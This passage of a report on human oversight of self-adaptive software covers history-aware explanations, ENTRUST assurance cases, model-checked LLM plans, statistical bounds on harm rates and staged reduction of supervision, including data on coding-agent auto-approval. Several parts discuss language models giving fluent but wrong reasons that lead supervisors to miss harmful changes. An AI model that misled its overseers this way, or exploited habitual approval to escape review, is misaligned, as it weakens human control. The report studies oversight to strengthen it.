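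This is better suited to setting goals than to stopping a change. The owners of the news site could use it to find the weight on cost at which the autoscaler begins to remove pictures. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* reports that people found a related process for agreeing on such weights more understandable and transparent, and its mechanisms for detecting and resolving conflicts very useful. These opinions don't show whether people chose better weights.

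### Explaining what has happened over time

Some problems are visible only in a sequence of changes. A single decision to accept lower reliability to save money may be reasonable, but 300 such decisions in a row suggest a problem. In *History-Aware Explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues therefore add a record of past behaviour to the MAPE-K loop. They point out that earlier work covers when to provide an explanation but not how to build one.

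Their software stores the system's goals, observations and decisions in a temporal graph database, which records how items and the links between them change over time. It saves only the changes at each step to keep the history compact. People can query the history and see the results as charts or text. They can also adjust the system's priorities with "+" and "−" buttons, and the record shows whether a person or the system made each decision.

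The researchers tested this on a simulated system that protects data by copying it between servers. The system can connect the servers through a minimum spanning tree, which uses just enough links to connect them all and is cheaper and faster, or through a redundant network, which has spare links and is more reliable. The targets were satisfaction levels of at least 0.8 for cost, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance.

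The simulation ran for 1,000 time steps. From step 324, the minimum spanning tree repeatedly lost data packets, and reliability fell below its target. The system still kept choosing the tree because its initial priorities favoured it. At step 646, a developer who had been following the charts asked about giving reliability a higher priority. The software described the likely effect, and the developer made the change. Average reliability then met its target, while cost and performance became slightly worse but stayed within their targets.

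Parra-Ullauri and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop approach, but the developer was on the loop, because the simulated system kept running without waiting for approval. The intervention is a good example of what a person in that role can contribute. The developer corrected priorities that were wrong for the new conditions, even though no single adaptation needed cancelling.

The experiment shows that the buttons work and that the history contains the relevant information, but not that the history helped, because nobody tried the task without it. The people who evaluated the software had also built the data-copying system, and the researchers assumed that operators were attentive, experienced and calm. The system ran with poor reliability for 322 steps before the developer intervened. A simple alarm on the reliability average might have alerted the developer much sooner, and the history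 could then have helped explain the alarm.

On the news site, a history of past surges would give the engineer the most useful comparison. If the notice showed that the last two surges with a slow database had both ended in an outage, the engineer would understand the danger at once. The autoscaler's designer could provide this history with a simple search of old records.

### Predicting failure and giving the main factors

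A person may also need to know in advance that a plan is likely to fail. EASE (Exploration, Analysis and Explanation) predicts this for teams of people and robots. *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, illustrates it with a hospital robot that escorts a patient to a waiting room, helps a doctor fetch equipment, and then takes the patient to the doctor's office. The mission succeeds if the robot completes all three tasks within a time limit.

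Before the mission, designers build a model that includes the robot's speed and battery, where people are, how quickly they tire and how likely the patient is to follow instructions. The software then simulates the mission many times under different conditions. For each set of conditions, it estimates the probability of success with a margin of error, and counts the conditions as safe only if the lower end of that margin is above a chosen threshold.

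These simulations take too long to run during a mission, so EASE uses 1,000 of the results to train and check a faster program that predicts success or failure. The best version had an AUC of 0.87, which means it would rank a randomly chosen mission that would succeed above a randomly chosen one that would fail about 87 per cent of the time.

During the mission, a technique called LIME explains each prediction by making small changes to the current conditions, recording how the prediction changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. In one example, the predicted probability of failure was 0.99. The main reason was the patient's tendency to disobey instructions (weight 0.56), while the patient's age and fatigue profile slightly reduced the risk (weight −0.19).

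A ranked list like this is quick to read and can suggest a remedy, such as asking a nurse to accompany the patient. But it explains the fast program's prediction, and that program only approximates a simulation, which itself only approximates the hospital. A large weight also doesn't prove that changing the factor would save the mission. The score of 0.87 applies only to the predictions, so it doesn't show whether hospital staff would make better decisions with the explanations.

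Bersani and colleagues also planned to add prescriptive analytics, which recommend what to do about a predicted failure. A recommendation would save the supervisor time, but it may also be wrong, so the supervisor would need to see its alternatives and uncertainty too.

### Language models as explainers

Templates, charts and ranked lists suit questions that the designer foresaw. A language model could read the autoscaler's logs, goals and plans, write a notice for a particular reader, and answer questions such as "Has this happened before?" An autoscaler's records are mostly numbers and codes that an editor or owner would struggle to read, so language models seem well suited to transparency, one of the purposes in the roadmap by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

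A fluent explanation can mislead by giving the wrong reason. Suppose that during the database fault a language model writes, "A popular story has increased traffic, so the site is adding 13 servers to keep pages fast." The records include the rise in traffic and the 13 servers but no popular story, because the autoscaler has no data about stories. The model supplied the usual cause of a surge. The engineer now has less reason to check the database than if the notice had contained only the request rate.

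Suppose that, in the invented supervision example, the explanation is misleading in this way for a share w of harmful changes, and the supervisor catches only 10 per cent of those changes instead of 80. At q = 0.10, the expected loss rises from 4.9 to 4.9 + 7w. When w is above about 0.27, this exceeds the unaided supervisor's loss of 6.8, and the supervisor would do better with no explanation.

Only one change in ten is harmful at that rate, so the misleading explanations would make up less than 3 per cent of the total. A language model could therefore explain 97 per cent of changes correctly and still do more harm than good, if its mistakes were about the harmful ones. This is quite plausible, because harmful changes tend to happen in unusual conditions, where the usual explanation is wrong. A designer should separately measure how accurate the explanations of harmful changes are, using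 recorded or simulated faults if real ones are rare.

Explanations are harder to check when the language model also chooses the adaptation. An ordinary planner leaves a record of the rule or calculation behind its choice, which people can compare with the explanation. A language model's stated reason is more generated text and may omit the information that determined the choice. One way to test the reason is to change the input it cites and run the decision again. If the explanation attributes the 13 servers to a rate of 1,800 requests per second, but the model still outputs 13 when the rate is 800, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. This test takes many repetitions, so designers should run it before launch rather than during an incident.

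It is safer to give the language model a smaller role. Ordinary software can fill in the trigger, the plan and the time left directly from the records, as Garlan's template does with routes. The language model can then answer questions, linking each factual claim to the reading that supports it and labelling any guess about causes as a guess. The links let the engineer check a claim quickly, though the model can still cite a correct reading and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

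The explanations could be tested by replaying past changes, good and harmful, to engineers with and without them, and counting how many harmful changes the engineers catch, how many good ones they block, and how long they take. The owners also need these figures to calculate whether supervision is worthwhile. This would be a better test than asking engineers whether the explanations are clear, since a false explanation can be very clear. In Garlan's study, explanations raised participants' confidence by 0.42 points on a five-point scale, which was welcome because their answers also improved. A fluent but false explanation might raise confidence without improving answers.

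## Gathering evidence that the system is trustworthy

The harm rate largely determines whether supervision is worthwhile, so the system's owners need good evidence of that rate. Self-adaptation makes this evidence harder to gather. Engineers usually test a program before release and expect the same program to run afterwards, but a self-adaptive system may soon leave the configuration they tested.

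Suppose engineers tested the news site with 5, 10 and 20 servers. The autoscaler can choose any number from 1 to 40 and turn pictures on or off, which gives 80 configurations. On a busy night it could choose 33 servers without pictures, a combination nobody has tested, when the database has grown since the tests.

Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that assurance has to continue throughout a system's life. The system must meet its requirements before, during and after each adaptation. The requirements during an adaptation are easy to forget. For example, an autoscaler that sends readers to a server that is still booting loses requests, even if the old and new configurations are both sound.

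Checking a system during operation also leaves far fewer possibilities to cover. Before release, engineers have to allow for every value that traffic, faults and settings might take, but many of those values are known by the time the system runs. Cheng and colleagues list latency, availability and reliability among the qualities that are easier to guarantee at run time than at design time.

### What the evidence is meant to support

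*Towards Understanding Trust in Self-adaptive Systems* (Van Landuyt, Halász et al., 2024) reviews 16 articles on trust from the proceedings of the SEAMS symposium. It describes trust as a broad concept that covers diverse notions and techniques, and says there is still no clear view of the state of the art after more than a decade of work. The review classifies which qualities of a system trust affects, which participants help to establish it, and how researchers describe or measure it.

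The review introduces the subject by saying that these systems need to be "trusted or considered trustworthy", but people can do both without good evidence. Similarly, a "trust score" could mean either a server's record of answering on time or users' answers to a questionnaire.

An assessor should therefore ask for a specific claim, such as "With a healthy database and up to 2,000 requests per second, fewer than one per cent of the autoscaler's proposed changes are harmful." This claim includes the task, the conditions and a number that evidence could contradict.

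### Four kinds of evidence

Testing and simulation usually come first, and practitioners rely on testing more than on anything else. A test runs the real software in a limited number of situations. A simulation replaces some real parts with a model, so engineers can try thousands of surges overnight, including ones that would be dangerous on the live site. Both can reveal faults only in situations that somebody thought to include. Testing the parts separately also reveals little about how they work together. A consultant whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed estimated that "one-button" operation of an underwater vehicle would have to be broken down into 250 testable parts. Even if all 250 passed their tests, engineers would still have to check how the parts interact.

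Formal verification can cover every behaviour of a model. A model checker works through all the states the model can reach and can prove, for example, that the adaptation loop never gets stuck. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely an outcome is. Neither method covers behaviour that the model leaves out.

Monitoring measures the real system during operation. One useful measure is settling time, which is how long the system takes to reach the desired state after it detects a need to adapt. For the news site, this should be a little over two minutes. Monitoring shows how the system has behaved so far, but an alarm may come after the damage has started. It also doesn't establish causes, since pages that slow down after a change might have slowed down anyway.

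While people supervise the system, they can record how many changes it proposes and how many of those are harmful. This record is the most direct evidence of the harm rate in real conditions, but it accumulates slowly.

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, the claim that a heating system's software is safe could rest on three smaller claims: the control function is safe, the monitoring function is safe, and neither can interfere with the other. Simulation might support the first, testing the second, and formal proof the third. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control already use assurance cases.

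### How ENTRUST completes an assurance case during operation

Engineers cannot finish an assurance case before release if they don't know which configurations the system will choose. ENTRUST, which Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, developed, divides the work between the engineers and the running system. It has seven stages:

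1. The engineers model the managing system, the managed system and the surroundings. They leave blanks for values they cannot know yet, such as how fast a sensor will work on a given day.
2. They verify the model of the managing system. In the researchers' version, a model checker tests nine general properties, for example that the loop cannot deadlock and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. The engineers also verify the failsafe, which is what the system does when it finds no acceptable configuration.
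3. They start from a template for the assurance case and fill in the parts that these results support. Placeholders mark the evidence still to come.
4. They assemble the managing system. Tested software runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into a program and risk adding errors.
5. They install the system and start it, preferably in a failsafe configuration.
6. During operation, the loop measures the missing values and enters them in the models. It then checks the candidate configurations against the requirements, selects one that passes and carries out the change.
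7. The system puts the new results into the remaining placeholders, which completes the case for the current configuration.

Stages 6 and 7 repeat after each change that requires an adaptation. The system keeps every version of the case, so an auditor can later see why the system chose a particular configuration.

Calinescu and colleagues also intend the cases to help human operators approve major changes. For smaller changes, which the system makes within seconds, people would have to read the case afterwards.

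### The underwater vehicle and the trading system

The researchers first applied ENTRUST to a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the ocean, such as salinity. Operators cannot stay in contact with such a vehicle during a mission, so it has to adapt without them. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it should choose the one with the best balance of energy use and speed. If it finds no such configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor, it must stop.

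The vehicle can use seven combinations of active sensors and 21 speeds, which gives 147 configurations. In one scenario, it was using sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements per second to one. The system checked all 147 configurations, discarded those that broke a requirement, and selected the remaining one that minimised its cost function, which was sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

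The full simulation lasted 2,100 seconds and included two more failures. If the vehicle had kept its original configuration, it would have violated the requirement of 20 measurements every time.

| Failure | Accurate measurements per 10 metres without adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s |
| Sensor 2 slows down | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s |
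| Sensors 2 and 3 both slow down | 7 | Sensor 1 alone at 2.1 m/s |

The researchers also ran 30 experiments for each number of sensors on the vehicle, from three to six, with random energy use and cost weights. The system found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

They also studied a prototype currency-trading system, modelled on one at a European brokerage. It combines six services, such as market data and order handling, and can choose between two providers for each, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90 per cent of runs must succeed, and the services may take no more than five seconds in total. If the system finds no acceptable configuration within two seconds of a change, it skips the order so that it cannot trade on stale data.

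When the reliability of one market-data provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the system switched to a provider with a reliability of 0.995 at twice the price. This left some reliability to spare, so the system also moved its economic analysis to a provider that was slightly less reliable but faster.

Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system, which left the trading system little time to spare. The time grows exponentially. With three providers for each service, the 3⁶ = 729 configurations would take about 22 seconds to check, at about 30 milliseconds each. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations and suggest faster methods for larger systems.

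These results are good evidence that the method works as designed, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in real vehicles or markets, because the researchers simulated the failures and evaluated their own method. They also assumed that the managed system and its requirements were correct, and they had not yet taken an assurance case to a regulator.

### Checking plans written by language models

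ENTRUST chooses from a known set of configurations by calculation. Some newer managing systems use a language model as the planner, an approach included in Li and colleagues' roadmap. A language model can produce different plans from the same input, so one successful test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Suppose a model responds to a surge by requesting 13 servers in 49 runs out of 50 and 130 in the other. It would pass a ten-run test about 82 per cent of the time, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

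One remedy is to check every new plan before executing it. Another is to have the language model write a plan once, verify it, and then reuse it without calling the model again. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) combines the two.

The main example is a simulated robot that has to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on the way to each with probability at least 0.7.

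The language model writes an ordered list of rules. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal, does not hit a wall and cannot slip into the obstacle's path. The rules mention no particular map, so the robot can use them in other buildings.

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the worst-case probabilities on a few training maps. If the rules fail, the language model receives the states where runs most often go wrong and writes a new version. Ordinary software then tries small edits, such as adding a condition to a rule. Before each run on a new map, the system checks the rules again on a model of that map. If they fail, it tries other rules from its library and then has the language model write new ones.

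A finished rule list always selects the same move in the same situation, so the language model's variability affects how the list is written but not how the robot follows it.

The check made a large difference. The table shows the average share of new maps on which rules written by one language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, met every requirement.

| How the rules were produced | Maps with random obstacles | Maps with a regular layout |
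|---|---|---|
| First draft | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| Repeated attempts without feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Feedback from the checker, then small edits | 91.3% | 89.4% |

First drafts met the requirements on only 50 per cent of the random maps and 37 per cent of the regular ones, even though these maps were in the prompt. The finished rules still failed on about a tenth of new maps, so the check before each run is essential. It lets the owners use an unreliable planner without carrying out its bad plans.

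The drawback is that the system sometimes has no plan to carry out. In tests on a version of the game Pac-Man, where the probability of capture could be at most 0.56, no rules passed for games of length 25 or 30, so the system postponed all 13 of those games. Arya and colleagues had switched off a slower fallback that calculates a strategy for one game at a time and could have handled them.

Checking a stored rule list typically took 2.7 seconds, but producing a new one took 808 seconds, or over 13 minutes. A news site that has to respond within two minutes could therefore use a stored list but could not wait for a new one. In the robot experiments, stored rules were enough for about 85 per cent of runs in three hand-picked sequences and about 95 per cent in random sequences.

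Other researchers apply checks at different points in the process. Arya and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gross and others that verifies the decisions of a language model that selects each action itself, though only for one environment at a time. In 2026 work by Töpfer and others, a language model writes the managing software and revises it when test runs break a constraint. This is easier to apply to complicated software, but tests can miss violations that occur outside the runs tried. Saccon and others (2026) use a language model to write a description of the environment, from which a model checker derives the plan. If that description contains a mistake, the plan could be provably correct for the described environment but wrong for the real one.

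### When the model is wrong

Any verified plan can fail in this way if its model is inaccurate, whoever wrote the model. On the night of the database fault, a model checker using the autoscaler's model would have approved the 13 servers, because in that model more servers always make pages faster. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the models, which they assume are exact.

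Even a small error in a probability can matter. Suppose a robot has to pass the moving obstacle twice, with a 0.15 probability of slipping into it each time. It avoids the obstacle both times with probability 0.85² ≈ 0.72, which is above the required 0.7. If a wet floor raises the probability of slipping to 0.20, the probability of avoiding the obstacle falls to 0.64, and the same plan no longer meets the requirement.

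Designers have several partial replies to this objection. One is to have the system update the model from its own measurements, as ENTRUST does with sensor rates. This would help with the wet floor but not with the database, because better estimates of the request rate cannot add a variable that the model lacks.

They can also require a safety margin. A route that passes the obstacle only once succeeds with probability 0.85 on a dry floor and 0.80 on a wet one, so it meets the requirement on both. A margin protects against moderate errors in the numbers, but not against a model that predicts the wrong direction of change.

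Comparing the model's predictions with what happens can expose a missing variable, but only after the change. It is better to test an important assumption directly, for example by checking the database's response time before adding servers.

Some failsafes do not protect against errors in the system's model. The underwater vehicle stops if no configuration passes the check or if the check takes too long. If the model is wrong and a bad configuration passes in time, neither condition is met and the vehicle keeps going. A failsafe based on a direct measurement, such as a depth limit, does not have this weakness.

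Verification is worth doing because it can rule out whole classes of error that testing might miss. But the owners also need a record of what happened in real conditions, because verification cannot establish how often the model itself is wrong.

### What a supervised record proves

Suppose the autoscaler has proposed n changes and none was harmful. If the harm rate is q and the changes are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 0.05:

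(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. With one harmful change, the equation also has to include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so q ≈ 4.7/n

With two harmful changes, the bound is about 6.3/n.

| Independent changes | None harmful | One harmful | Two harmful |
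|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

Two of the news site's 200 changes were harmful, which suggests a harm rate of one per cent, but the true rate could be three times as high.

Most systems cannot build up a long enough operating record to demonstrate very low failure rates. At 200 changes a year, the news site would need 150 years without a harmful change to lower the bound to 0.01 per cent. The driver-assistance architect in Bosch and colleagues' study has a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which would likewise take about 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need 82 years. Evidence that a system meets such a target has to come mainly from its design, because the driving record can only show that the design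 falls well short.

The system's record has to count every harmful change it proposed, including those the supervisor stopped. Suppose a website's autoscaler proposes two harmful changes in a year, the supervising engineer cancels both, and the site has no outages. This shows that the engineer and autoscaler work well together, but not that the autoscaler would be safe alone. When nobody can tell whether a cancelled change would have done harm, the cautious choice is to count it as harmful.

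Some harm also goes unnoticed. An outage is hard to miss, but the removal of the flood map's pictures might never appear in the logs. If people recognise only a share c of harmful changes, a record of n changes with no recognised harm gives an upper bound of about 3/(cn) on the rate of harmful changes. With c = 0.5 and n = 300, the bound is 2 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent it would be if people recognised every harmful change.

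The changes are often not independent either. Suppose the 300 changes were made on 30 busy evenings, ten on each. Changes on the same evening respond to the same traffic with the same database, so they may well all be safe or all be harmful. If every evening's changes share one outcome, the site has had only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. Pooling data from many sites has a similar weakness if they all run the same software, because one hidden fault could affect them all on the same day.

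The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. If both harmful changes were among the ten made while the database was slow, as supposed earlier, the upper bound is about 51 per cent for those ten and about 1.6 per cent for the other 190, so the overall bound of 3.1 per cent describes neither condition well.

Owners should choose such categories before looking at the results. If they wait until something goes wrong and then put the failures in a separate category, the remaining changes will always look safer than they are. Restarting the count after each failure and quoting only the latest clean run has the same effect.

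### When evidence expires

Any record describes a particular system under particular conditions. If the system or the conditions change substantially, the owners can no longer count the old adaptations towards the current bound.

| What changed | Why the old record no longer applies | What the owners can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as a new database | The same change may have a different effect | Evidence about software that did not change |
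| Goals, such as pages in half a second instead of one | A change that met the old goal may fail the new one | Old logs, if they contain enough detail to judge past changes again |
| A retrained or replaced planning model | The new model may make different choices from the same readings | Old situations, replayed to see what the new model proposes |

Replaying old situations is quick and can expose obvious mistakes, but it shows only what the new planner would propose. If the new planner's proposal differs from the old one's, nobody knows how the site would have responded.

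An assurance case links each claim to its evidence, which helps to limit how much evidence is lost when the system changes. For example, moving a news site to a new database invalidates its harm-rate record and any simulation that used the old database, but the proof that the adaptation loop cannot deadlock still holds. ENTRUST automatically replaces evidence after changes its designers anticipated, such as a slower sensor. For a new requirement, or a kind of failure that the models do not represent, engineers have to revise the models and verify them again.

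Planners that use language models need particular care because an outside company may run the model. Arya and colleagues, concerned mainly with repeating the experiments, point out that providers can change or retire their models. An owner's planner could therefore change while everything on site stays the same. The owner should keep the model at one version where possible, log that version with every adaptation, and treat a new version or a rewritten prompt as a new planner. Rules that the system has already verified and stored are safer in this respect because they stay the same when the model changes.

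Frequent retraining may leave no version in use long enough to build a useful record. If the news site retrained its planner every three months, each version would propose about 50 changes, and even a clean record would leave an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the rate of bad changes. The owners could retrain less often or rely more on checks of individual plans.

Gradual changes are easier to overlook. Traffic that grows by 5 per cent a month is up by 80 per cent after a year, although no single month looks like a new environment. The owners can guard against this by storing the record with the range of conditions it covers, such as up to 2,000 requests per second and a database response time below 50 milliseconds. The autoscaler can then alert the engineer when readings move outside that range.

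## Reducing human intervention in steps, and restoring it

Owners who have good evidence of a system's harm rate can use it to decide how much supervision to keep. They usually have options between approving every change and watching none. They can give the system more independence on one type of change at a time, and withdraw that independence when the evidence no longer applies.

### Five steps from advice to sampling

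On the news site, the move from approval to supervision could go through five steps:

1. **Recommend only.** The autoscaler proposes a change, and the engineer carries it out by hand or ignores it.
2. **Approve each.** The autoscaler prepares the change and makes it once the engineer approves.
3. **Act unless vetoed.** The autoscaler announces the change, waits a minute, and goes ahead unless the engineer objects.
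4. **Act and report.** The autoscaler acts at once and sends a notice, and the engineer can still cancel or reverse the change.
5. **Sample for review.** The autoscaler acts and keeps a log. The engineer later examines a random selection of changes, and responds at once to alarms.

The engineer moves from in the loop to on the loop when the autoscaler starts to carry out actions unless the engineer vetoes them. Reviewing a sample of those actions counts as supervision only if alarms arrive in time and the engineer can stop the autoscaler.

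| Step | Evidence needed to enter | Permitted changes | What sends the autoscaler back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | It has passed its tests and simulations | None without the engineer | Engineers reject most proposals, so it returns to testing |
| Approve each | 20 proposals, none harmful | Any change the engineer can examine before it starts | A harmful proposal that nobody can explain |
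| Act unless vetoed | 60 proposals, none harmful, and engineers who have cancelled test changes within the minute | Adding up to 13 servers while the database is healthy | A harmful change that nobody vetoed |
| Act and report | A record that is still clean, and a successful rehearsal of reversing a change | The same changes, if the engineer can reverse them cleanly | A harmful change, a failed reversal, or readings outside the range that the record covers |
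| Sample for review | 80 proposals, none harmful, and alarms that detected simulated faults | The same changes, with a cap on servers added per hour | A harmful change, a missed alarm, or a new version of the planner |

Each total includes every proposal since the first recommendation, even those the engineer rejected, so the autoscaler needs 80 proposals in all. The requirement of 20 is a matter of judgment, while the 60 is based on the earlier estimate that waiting six minutes for approval saves requests only if more than about 5 per cent of changes are harmful. After 60 clean proposals, the upper bound on the harm rate is just under 5 per cent.

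Different kinds of change can be at different steps at the same time. Deleting a server that may hold the only copy of some data should stay at "approve each", however many servers the autoscaler has added safely. Large changes should also stay at "approve each" while the database is slow.

### Why about 80 clean proposals

In the invented example where each harmful change loses 100 points, supervision with explanations is worthwhile only if the harm rate is above 0.037. If none of n independent proposals is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. The owners therefore need about 80 harmless proposals in a row (3 / 0.037) to bring the bound down to 0.037, and could then drop routine review.

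The news site makes 200 changes a year and could reach the required 80 in about five months. But if it makes ten changes on each busy evening and all ten share one outcome, the owners should count evenings instead. At 20 busy evenings a year, reaching 80 would take four years. If people recognise only 80 per cent of harmful changes, the requirement also rises, from 80 to about 100.

Eighty is a cautious figure. An owner who initially treated every possible harm rate as equally likely, and cared only about the average loss, could stop reviewing after 25 clean proposals. The longer record protects better against a lucky start, which matters because harmful changes are harder to notice after routine review ends.

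The test can also reject a good system. An autoscaler with a true harm rate of one per cent is well below the break-even, yet it has only a 45 per cent chance of making 80 proposals without a harmful one. The owners could instead require no more than two harmful proposals in 170, which gives about the same upper bound. The same autoscaler would pass that test about 76 per cent of the time. The owners have to choose the test beforehand, since extending a failed test until the system passes would defeat its purpose.

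Last year's upper bound of 3.1 per cent would be acceptable as an average, but both harmful changes happened while the database was slow. The owners should therefore drop routine review only for changes made while the database is healthy, and only after new data confirm that those changes are safe enough.

### Higher stakes need longer records

The break-even point falls as a harmful change does more damage, so the required record grows in proportion. The other figures in this table are unchanged.

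| Points lost per harmful change | Break-even harm rate | Clean proposals needed | Time at 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.037 | 80 | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 800 | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 8,000 | 40 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 800,000 | 4,000 years |

A record of 80 clean proposals can therefore justify relying on a system for one task and be far too short for another where mistakes have worse consequences. Such a record is still compatible with a harm rate of 3.7 per cent. If a harmful change would lose 10,000 points, the expected loss at that rate would be 370 points per change without supervision and about 77 with it.

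Track record alone cannot show that a system is safe from rare disasters. Over 40 years the site would replace its database, its planner and probably the whole autoscaler, and each replacement would make some of the evidence outdated. The record may also lack the combination of conditions that would cause a disaster. For example, eighty ordinary evenings provide little information about an evening when the database fails during an election.

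Safety engineers have not solved this problem either. The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed plans to collect evidence across four or five future software releases instead of judging each release alone. This makes a longer record possible, but someone still has to show that evidence from one release applies to the next. The architect said the field lacks the tools and methods to make that argument today.

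Reducing the harm is often easier than proving that it is rare. Suppose wrongly deleting a server loses 10,000 points because its data is gone for good. If the site keeps the deleted server's disk for a week, the same mistake might lose only 100 points, and the required record would fall from 8,000 proposals to 80. The owners would need evidence that the disks are recoverable, which they can get in an afternoon by restoring a few.

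Developers who use AI coding agents, which write code and run commands for them, seem to want similar protection. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026 about what would make them grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 per cent mentioned reliability, 35 per cent being able to see what the agent does and why, 34 per cent limits on what it may do, and 19 per cent ways to contain or undo mistakes. The last figure seems low, because a dependable way to undo changes can greatly shorten the track record an owner needs before reducing intervention.

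### Staged release in practice

Some practitioners already work this way. Besides the respondent who wrote "human supervision until confident", another in the industry survey by Weyns and colleagues combined extensive testing with a "gradual release of human supervision levels" once the system went live. A third sent a new system 10 per cent of the traffic, then 20 per cent, and so on until the team knew its normal load and delays. That method limits how many users a mistake can reach while the system has only a short track record.

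Only two of the survey answers about reducing risk mentioned gradual roll-out or rolling back, and the survey did not measure whether staged release worked.

In the study by Bosch and colleagues, the consultant on underwater vehicles wanted to "incrementally release the human". The consultant described engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. During a trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch, which the engineers had kept as a separate way to stop it. The earlier tests were poor evidence for the new vehicle because they had covered a less autonomous one.

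There is much more data on coding agents, although they do a wider variety of things than an autoscaler. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the company's own agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

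Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. If so, these users moved from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight without anyone telling them to.

The data fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. A higher interruption rate also doesn't mean that users caught more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck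 or doing too much.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1 per cent. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the other developers for six of the seven types of action.

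The stakes and the evidence seem to have had too little influence, although these are self-reports and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk action at a glance. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on which actions need approval instead of leaving this to each person's habits. They also found that only 20 per cent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, a team cannot count harmful proposals and has no record on which to base the next step.

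A company can also reduce manual review for many users at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on several subscription plans, the agent works for longer without manual review unless the user chooses otherwise. The company reports that automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Data pooled from many users can reveal rare problems sooner than one user's experience, but the company that sells the product collected and assessed this data.

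The 97 per cent may mean that nearly all the requests were safe, or that many users had stopped reading them. An owner should therefore not count an approved proposal as harmless until someone has checked the result.

The same problem could affect software that adjusts its own level of supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals, rejections and edits to learn how often to ask. If the developer approves requests out of habit, the agent could learn from very weak evidence to ask less often. Its designers have not yet tested it in a user study. A safer version might learn only from approvals of requests that the developer took time to examine, or from what happened afterwards.

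### How many systems one person can supervise

When a system needs less attention, its owners may want to give the supervisor more systems to look after. Researchers who study human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. A simple estimate of fan-out is:

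fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an autoscaler can run unattended for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention, one engineer can supervise (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 of them, a fan-out of 10. If it can run for 29 minutes, the engineer can supervise 30. With neglect time still at nine minutes, a clearer notice that cuts the interaction to 30 seconds could raise the fan-out from 10 to 19 without making any of the autoscalers more autonomous.

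*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats the operator's free time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different equation, based on activity time, or how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. Neglect time is the safer basis for oversight because activity time can be much longer. For example, an autoscaler could run for months without a command, but its owners might not want to leave it unwatched for an hour.

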